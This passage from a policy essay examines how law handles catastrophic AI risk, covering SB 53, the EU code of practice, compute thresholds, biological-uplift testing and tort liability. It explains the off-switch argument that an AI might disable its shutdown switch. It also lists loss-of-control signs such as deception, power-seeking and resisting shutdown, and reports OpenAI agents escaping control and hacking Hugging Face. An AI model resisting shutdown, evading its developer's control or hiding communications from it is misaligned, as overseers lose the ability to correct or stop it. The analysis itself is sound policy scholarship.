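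Congress has protected such work in some fields. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 shields analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations, but leaves the patient's medical record open to discovery. In aviation, claimants in a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, though they can generally use the investigators' factual reports. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from the safety practices of aviation and nuclear power, and aviation's safety system includes this legal protection for analysis.

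The same division would suit AI fairly well. A court could shield a company's discussion of why a safeguard failed, if the company shared it with a regulator, and still give claimants the logs and test scores. A broader privilege would be dangerous because it would cover the kind of evidence the Raines need and let a company hide the findings that the Meta whistleblowers say they wanted to publish or pursue.

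An AI company's terms of service often forbid the probing that good red-teaming requires, and the company can close an outside researcher's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to do either to people who investigate in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The promise would be voluntary, so it would be least reliable when the findings embarrassed the company.

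Employees take the greatest personal risk. Grassley (2026) wrote to Meta about alleged continuing retaliation against whistleblowers and asked for a response by 5 August. In 2025 the senator had introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect employees who report AI security flaws or violations to the government or within their company. Much of what Robinson described, such as sprinting between launches, breaks no specific law, so a statute that protects only reports of violations would not cover an employee who reported it. Such a statute would also help a Meta researcher told to destroy evidence more than one told to leave out a question.

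## Laws that define catastrophic risk: the EU code of practice and California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if it breaks no specific law. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for handling serious safety incidents who tell the authorities or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, would probably have been covered. It is much less clear that a complaint about rushed launches would have been, because the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines using numerical thresholds.

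### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk in two parts. The first is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The second is that the incident must involve the model in at least one of these ways:

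- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawyers would recognise "foreseeable" and "materially contribute" from negligence cases, while the list follows what safety researchers were already testing for. Because a program cannot commit a crime, the second item covers conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

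Summaries of the law can misstate this structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the mass casualties and the three behaviours as four alternatives. On that reading, the OpenAI agents that escaped in May would have posed a catastrophic risk by evading control alone, but the statute also requires a risk of harm on the specified scale.

In Hand's terms, the definition sets a minimum for L, the size of the loss, but for P, its probability, it requires only that the risk be "material". If a release had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to kill 1,000 people, the expected toll would be 0.1 deaths a year, and a developer could argue either way about whether that risk is material. A product that kills one person a month, in separate incidents, has an expected toll 120 times higher but poses no catastrophic risk under the definition. The suits over ChatGPT and suicide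 therefore fall outside it however many there are, and so does hiring software that wrongly rejects a million people.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protection that most comparable frameworks have.

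### Systemic risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most heavily when they pose "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the models.

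This definition refers to the market largely because the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market. It sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses, so an engineer could not test a model against it. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to fill in the details.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides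 whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again.

The code also takes account of near misses, which courts mostly ignore. A signatory may have to reassess its whole safety framework if a near miss suggests that one of its models poses unacceptable risks. The signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure company lawyers somewhat, but it does not bind an American court deciding what a plaintiff may use as evidence.

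### From the off switch to Appendix 1

Researchers had worried about loss of control for years before it reached any statute. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist being turned off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can take an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide. If the human knows U and chooses well, waiting is worth

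E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worth less than acting at once, which is worth E[U]. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because the human would stop the harmful action. But if the robot is sure that U is +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks the human might press the switch by mistake, it does better to disable the switch. A system can therefore be dangerous without malice if it is too confident about what people want.

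A regulator could do little with that result. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, came closer to something testable. It proposed examining models for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and spreading copies of themselves, and separately for whether they are inclined to use those capabilities. The idea entered EU law in 2024, in one of the recitals that explain the AI Act's purpose, and the wording changed as the code's drafters worked on it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was the basis for the last round of comments.

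| Text | What it says about loss of control |
|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 110 (June 2024) | Refers to unintended problems of control related to "alignment with human intent" |
| First draft of the code (November 2024) | Inability to control powerful autonomous models, with automated AI research as a separate risk |
| Third draft (March 2025) | Inability to oversee and control autonomous models, where this may lead to large-scale threats. Adds a list of signs, such as self-replication and resisting shutdown |
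| Final code, Appendix 1 (July 2025) | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, power-seeking, and models that create or improve AI on their own |

The early versions described a kind of machine, so a developer could have argued that its model was not "autonomous" or "powerful" enough to qualify. The final version describes people losing the ability to do something, which is easier to check because engineers either can shut a model down or cannot. In May, OpenAI could shut down its agents, but it was not reliably directing them while they swapped messages on its package server. The list of causes is less useful to a lawyer because no court has interpreted "power-seeking" and researchers disagree about how to detect it.

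This vocabulary survived partly because of who led the drafting. The three working groups that wrote the safety chapter were chaired by Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and now one of the best-known voices on extreme AI risk; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most of the vice-chairs were researchers in AI or AI policy. Law professors helped lead the separate work on copyright, and that chapter reads much more like ordinary legal drafting.

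### How discrimination became the developer's decision

The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyber offence and loss of control, but discrimination is not among the four risks in the final version. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, writes that the drafters "seesawed" on what systemic risk meant. However, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* still gives risks to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk.

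Both descriptions are fair, because the final code identifies risks in two ways. A signatory must assess the four specified risks regardless of its own judgment. It must also compile a list of possible systemic risks, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, and then decide which of them its model poses. A signatory has to consider discrimination, which an appendix gives as an example, but can conclude that it isn't a systemic risk.

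The argument for this arrangement is that the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination isn't confined to the most capable models, as the screening software in Derek Mobley's lawsuit suggests, and the Act already regulates recruitment tools separately. Critics could fairly reply that the same definition names fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Applied consistently, the principle would also exclude manipulation, because people used fairly simple software to manipulate voters long before 2025, yet the code kept manipulation among its four risks.

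Civil-society groups objected most strongly to the third draft, which treated these risks as optional. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest in March 2025. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the code was narrowing the text they had agreed. The final code partly addressed these objections by requiring developers to consider these risks. Industry critics thought the code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

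In practice, the company whose model scores the CVs decides whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. Suppose its model accepts 50 applicants from one group and 38 from another. If older and weaker models did the same, the company could conclude that the problem is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off its list. That would be a reasonable reading of the Act, but a fairness researcher would question it as a reason to stop investigating.

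### Counting operations

The duties in both Europe and California depend heavily on how much computation went into training a model, which researchers count in operations such as multiplications. Legislators care about what the model can do, but a developer learns that only by training and testing it, while it plans and pays for the computation in advance.

The scientific case for using one to stand for the other owes a great deal to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as computation C grows:

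L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Even reductions of that size accompanied large gains in what models could do, and the curve let developers forecast a model's performance before training it.

Governments soon set legal thresholds along that curve. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports to the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A developer can argue against this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on benchmark results or the number of users.

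California's first attempt, SB 1047, defined the models it covered by a computation threshold and a cost of more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis of one version, a state body would have set the computation threshold from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in a message quoted by KQED that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom later signed SB 53, which is based on their work and also applies only to models above a size threshold.

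Under SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. For example, a model whose original training run used 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would then cover the model.

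### What Kaplan's figures do to the line

Kaplan (2026) published evidence on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the threshold of 10^26 operations is in the wrong place. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that, in many cases considerably fewer.

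Kaplan's figure seems to cover much the same stages of training as California's statute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other later stages. If it had covered only the first stage, the models might still have crossed California's threshold.

They may still differ in some cases. Under SB 53, if Anthropic makes one model by continuing to train another, the computation for both should count towards the new model. The reported clarification leaves open whether Anthropic added them up that way. A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to produce this synthetic data, while SB 53 does not mention it. A California official who wanted to dispute Anthropic's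 figures would start with these two points.

If the figures are right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic but not most of its 2026 models. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the line, or by starting to train one that it intends to take there. Kaplan's word "most" allows for some models above the line, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that these include the strongest, Mythos and Fable. But the law's main duties apply to individual models, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the line or tell the state about a critical incident involving it, though the law encourages it to report such incidents. Its system cards for those models would be voluntary, at least in California.

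The whistleblower rules are wider, covering catastrophic risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, whatever the model's size. An Anthropic employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that Anthropic had no duty to report.

The EU's threshold probably still works for now. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at half of California's threshold and five times the EU's. But training methods keep improving, which weakens any fixed threshold. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and about 3 × 10^25 in 2027. By 2029 it would be under the EU's threshold as well.

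SB 53 partly anticipates this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. But it can only recommend, and the statute directs it to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations is fairly simple and fairly easy to apply before training, whereas a test of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test.

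Measuring loss would get closer to measuring ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published how the loss of their models has fallen over time. But as Kaplan points out, loss describes a model after its first stage of training and does not reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A legal limit on loss would miss any abilities a developer added after that first stage.

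### A published promise

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, meaning frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, a think tank, estimated that the law covers five to eight companies. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for those capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from using its models internally. Each must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

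The statute doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and how it will respond if they are crossed. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it, but it can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines. A lawyer advising one of these companies would have a reason to recommend vague commitments, since the company can be sued only over promises it has made.

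The EU code goes somewhat further. Signatories have to set measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, based mainly on capabilities, and justify where they set them. They then commit to using those criteria to decide whether to develop, sell or use the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Signatories still choose their own limits, but the Commission's AI Office receives their frameworks without redactions, and the code requires the frameworks to match the state of the art. A company that sets a much weaker limit than its competitors therefore has to explain why.

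The Commission could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to 3% of that revenue, or $300 million, while California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation.

Safety researchers can fairly complain that legislators turned a question about capability, such as whether a model could help to kill 50 people, into a requirement that the company publish how it would find out. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) objects that developers write most of these disclosures themselves, that the reports tend to underestimate threats and leave out incidents, and that no frontier model has to meet a substantive standard before release. California's legislature considered tougher rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and the California Assembly's analysis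 of the late amendments shows that independent audits were among the provisions removed.

Defenders of disclosure answer that nobody yet knows where to put the limit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an evidence dilemma: a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may act too late. On this view, SB 53 exists partly to produce the evidence for better rules. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

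Dropping the question of acceptable risk made SB 53 enforceable in 2026. A judge can decide whether a company published a framework, followed it and told the truth about it, but would have no accepted standard for deciding whether a model that resists 43% of attacks is safe enough, and each side would bring an expert.

The claim that disclosure produces evidence is weaker so far, at least for people outside government. Incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish an anonymised report on incidents until January 2027, and the Hugging Face intrusion probably won't be in it, because it seems to fall outside the law's definition of an incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener,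 considers that gap a mistake.

### From disclosure to permission

The hacking incidents made stronger rules politically easier. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two new state laws deal with auditors, but as Moses notes, neither requires AI developers to hire one. A company that volunteers for an accredited audit under SB 813 gains a legal benefit, because the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability if someone later sues.

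The agencies reported in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists their main recommendations: the state should write the baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has not yet voted on these recommendations. The Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

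Congress has three major proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | The developer, in a published framework |
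| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | The developer, which justifies its limits to the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Bill | The developer in most cases. The regulator could block a dangerous model but would set no binding safety standards |
| California's recommendations | Awaiting legislation | The state, through baseline standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Bill | The regulator, which would have to approve an advanced model before release |
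| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The regulator, which could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act awkwardly lets a regulator block a dangerous model without a binding standard for what counts as dangerous. The regulator would have to justify each decision from scratch, and a developer whose launch was delayed would have a strong reason to challenge the decision in court. The MONITOR Act avoids some of this by requiring developers to get approval first. The United States treats new medicines in roughly the same way, though drug regulators can ask for a trial on patients, and no comparable trial is possible for a catastrophe.

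The SAFE AI Act combines the two professions' approaches most fully. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as a safety researcher might want, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as a plaintiff's lawyer might. Hacking laws require intent, but the liability provision would have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI regardless of what OpenAI's staff intended. The draft has only one Republican backer, however, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

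## Biological weapons: a harm measured before it happens

California's SB 53 lists expert-level help with a biological weapon among its catastrophic risks. Nobody has yet died from a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make, so a court would have no claimant, no loss to value and no chain of events to examine. Researchers have tried to measure the danger anyway, because a single successful attack could kill far more people than the 50 in the law's definition.

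### What a threshold decision rests on

Researchers want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with textbooks and the internet alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early trial at Anthropic, in which two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Removing the safeguards matters because a model that refuses to help looks harmless, even if it would be very useful to someone who got past the refusals. The institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it compared.

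Anthropic now combines several kinds of test. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its most capable model with fewer safeguards for vetted users, describes these:

| Test | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists work through scenarios with the model and score how much it helped | Few experts, and their scores are subjective |
| Team exercise | Biologists paired with AI specialists have 16 hours to solve a defensive problem, and independent experts grade the results | Produces plans on paper |
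| Automated tests | The model answers questions or completes tasks on a computer | A high score may not carry over to a laboratory |

Anthropic uses the results to judge whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a new weapon.

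Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, so the company assumed that it does. It therefore applies real-time filters on conversations, controls on who can get exemptions, and security against theft of the model. It judged that the model does not cross the higher threshold. Red-teamers reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted the user's framing, presented optimistic plans until somebody challenged them, and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

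The second decision depended on several results. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. In the team exercise, graders could not reliably tell the work of specialists from that of generalists. That result looks more worrying than the expert scores. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it depends heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of this risk.

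It has also become harder to tell which side of the threshold a model is on. In its June *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Anthropic called the same decision much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an update to the threshold for new weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the November decision that the next version is also below the threshold, but wants to know what score would have put it above, and doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in advance. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, since Anthropic already adds safeguards before a model clearly crosses the higher one.

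None of these tests measures Hand's P, the probability of harm. They estimate how much a model would help someone who tried to cause harm, but not how many people will try. They give some evidence about B, the burden of precautions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's filters sent some harmless biology questions, including everyday questions about health, to a weaker model, and that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%.

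### A trial with 153 novices

The strongest published evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that stood in for the skills a weapon-maker would need. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

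The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Other results favour the models slightly. The group with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

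So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to tell these apart. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A defence lawyer could fairly cite it as the best public experiment on the question, though the claimant's expert would be right to reply that it would probably have missed a large effect.

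The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Participants with access to models used those available in the summer of 2025 and had four hours of training in using them, and four in ten never uploaded a picture for analysis. People with more practice, or with tools built around the models, might do much better. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who are closer to the attackers Anthropic had in mind in June 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Other limits could lead the trial to overstate the risk, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

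### What 272 experts believe

When experiments can't answer a question, researchers often ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries using the Delphi method. In this method, a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. There were three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each of 24 risks, people with relevant expertise divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

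The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies continue as they are. If they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the dangers, the estimates stay above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The estimate for the category that includes biological weapons falls from 21% to 12%.

These numbers are easy to misread. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The weapons category also includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, so an expert who expected a single piece of malware to cause losses that large could give it a high score without expecting anyone to make a biological weapon. Readers also can't combine the scores into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10%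 chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that overall chance and point out that the risks are probably connected.

They also say that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated only risks within their own field. Specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. Hong and colleagues' trial is a small test of such predictions. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but fewer did.

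The panel's experts placed the main responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. This fits poorly with English law, under which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought a developer's liability becomes less likely as its model becomes more general.

### A $1 trillion loss and a $100 billion company

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, ordinarily requires an actual injury, so a dangerous capability alone is not grounds for a lawsuit. Tort law can still prevent harm if the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful.

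Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that causes $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss, P × L, is $100 million. A precaution that removes the risk for $50 million is clearly worth taking for society, and a company that skips it is negligent under Hand's formula. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it cannot lose more than that. Even if every victim is certain to win in court, its expected liability is only

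$100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million.

A company that considered only its own liability would not spend $50 million to save $10 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse. A company worth $1 trillion would spend the $50 million, but a start-up with the same model and $1 billion in assets would face an expected liability of only $100,000.

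The legal scholar Noam Kolt, who also took part in the Delphi study, raised a similar concern in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A black swan is a rare event with enormous consequences. Kolt argued that market forces are unlikely to deal with such risks, because the organisations that build AI do not pay for harms spread across society. Kolt also argued that proposals such as the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, aimed mostly at immediate harms. Kolt proposed regulation that would prepare for black swans, as governments do for pandemics and financial crises.

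### Weil's proposal

Weil wants to change tort law to cover these risks. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, introduces Weil as a specialist in climate law, another field where people who create a danger rarely pay for it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary, criticizes current American law for requiring claimants to prove negligence and for making punitive damages too hard to get. Weil would apply strict liability to the most advanced systems, as American courts already do to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite.

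Strict liability alone does not help in the example, because the company's $10 million already assumed that every victim wins. The more original idea concerns punitive damages. Since nobody could pay full compensation after a true catastrophe, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to bring that expected liability forward, by making the company pay for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In the example, $90 million of the expected loss falls on nobody who can pay. If smaller accidents come from the same carelessness, the award for one of them should be $90 million divided by the chance that it happens:

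| Chance of a smaller accident | Award needed | Could the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $90 billion | Barely |
| 1 in 5,000 | $450 billion | No |

In the top row, the company's expected liability rises from $10 million to $100 million, so the $50 million precaution pays for itself. The method works best for dangers that give frequent warnings. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to produce warnings.

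The proposal also gives a company a reason to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely, for example by blocking clumsy misuse while leaving the model just as useful to a skilled attacker. When commenters on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* discussed this, Weil agreed that it was a problem. Weil would make the award depend heavily on how much the precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that would halve the smaller harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, the award should be large, but if they would barely affect it, the award should be small. A jury would have to estimate this effect for a catastrophe that has never happened.

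The Constitution's limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident did $20 million of harm, an award of $9 billion would be 450 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $180 million, which, at a 1 in 100 chance, would add only $1.8 million to the company's expected liability. Courts can give some weight to harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Most of the potential victims of a pandemic would be outside the case.

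Weil's proposal to increase damages works less well for biological weapons than for many other dangers. If a company bans a user who asked for help with a weapon, or the police arrest someone with a half-finished plan, nobody has been injured, so nobody can claim damages.

### The fertiliser precedent

After a real attack, a claimant would have to show that the model helped cause it. Without good records, that could be hard to do using the relative-risk formula that lawyers apply in drug cases. Hong and colleagues' trial estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. At that rate, the model accounts for about 29% of the successes among people who used it. A safety researcher would consider 40% more successful attackers a disaster, but some courts look for a relative risk of 2, which is well above the trial's best estimate, though within its plausible range. Chat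 logs showing that an attacker was stuck until the model helped would be far better evidence than any ratio.

Courts also often treat an attacker's deliberate crime as breaking the link between a product and the harm. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, victims sued the makers of fertiliser that they said had gone into the bombs. Federal appeals courts rejected both claims, in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) and *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because the bombers' crimes came between the sale and the explosions.

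AI developers should not rely too heavily on those cases. A fertiliser maker sells a product for growing crops and does not talk to the bomber, whereas a developer's model answers each request and can refuse. Anthropic also publishes tests of whether its models could help someone make a weapon, so it would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable. In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers face a significant risk of liability when other people misuse their models, though they thought courts' treatment of the issue very uncertain and expected it to differ between states. They also warned that falling short of the industry's leading safety practices may add substantially to that risk. That warning gives developers a reason to copy one another's best tests, but it does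 not change the $10 million limit on the company in the example.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes changing the law more gradually than Weil would. Courts would keep negligence as the basis for liability but extend it in two ways. Companies would owe a duty of care covering financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, and claimants could use a product liability rule that lets a jury infer a fault from an obvious malfunction. Both changes might help Hugging Face, whose loss was mostly financial. They would do less for the victims of a biological attack, because a model that helps an attacker has not obviously malfunctioned.

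Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. One advantage of liability over a rule is that a company can look for the cheapest precaution itself, without waiting for a regulator to think of it. This advantage shrinks as the possible loss grows beyond what the company could pay.

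### Insurers start to exclude AI

Weil's other answer to bankruptcy is mandatory insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example had to carry $500 billion of cover, it and its insurer would together face an expected loss of $60 million, so the $50 million precaution would be worth taking. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the company's safeguards before setting a price.

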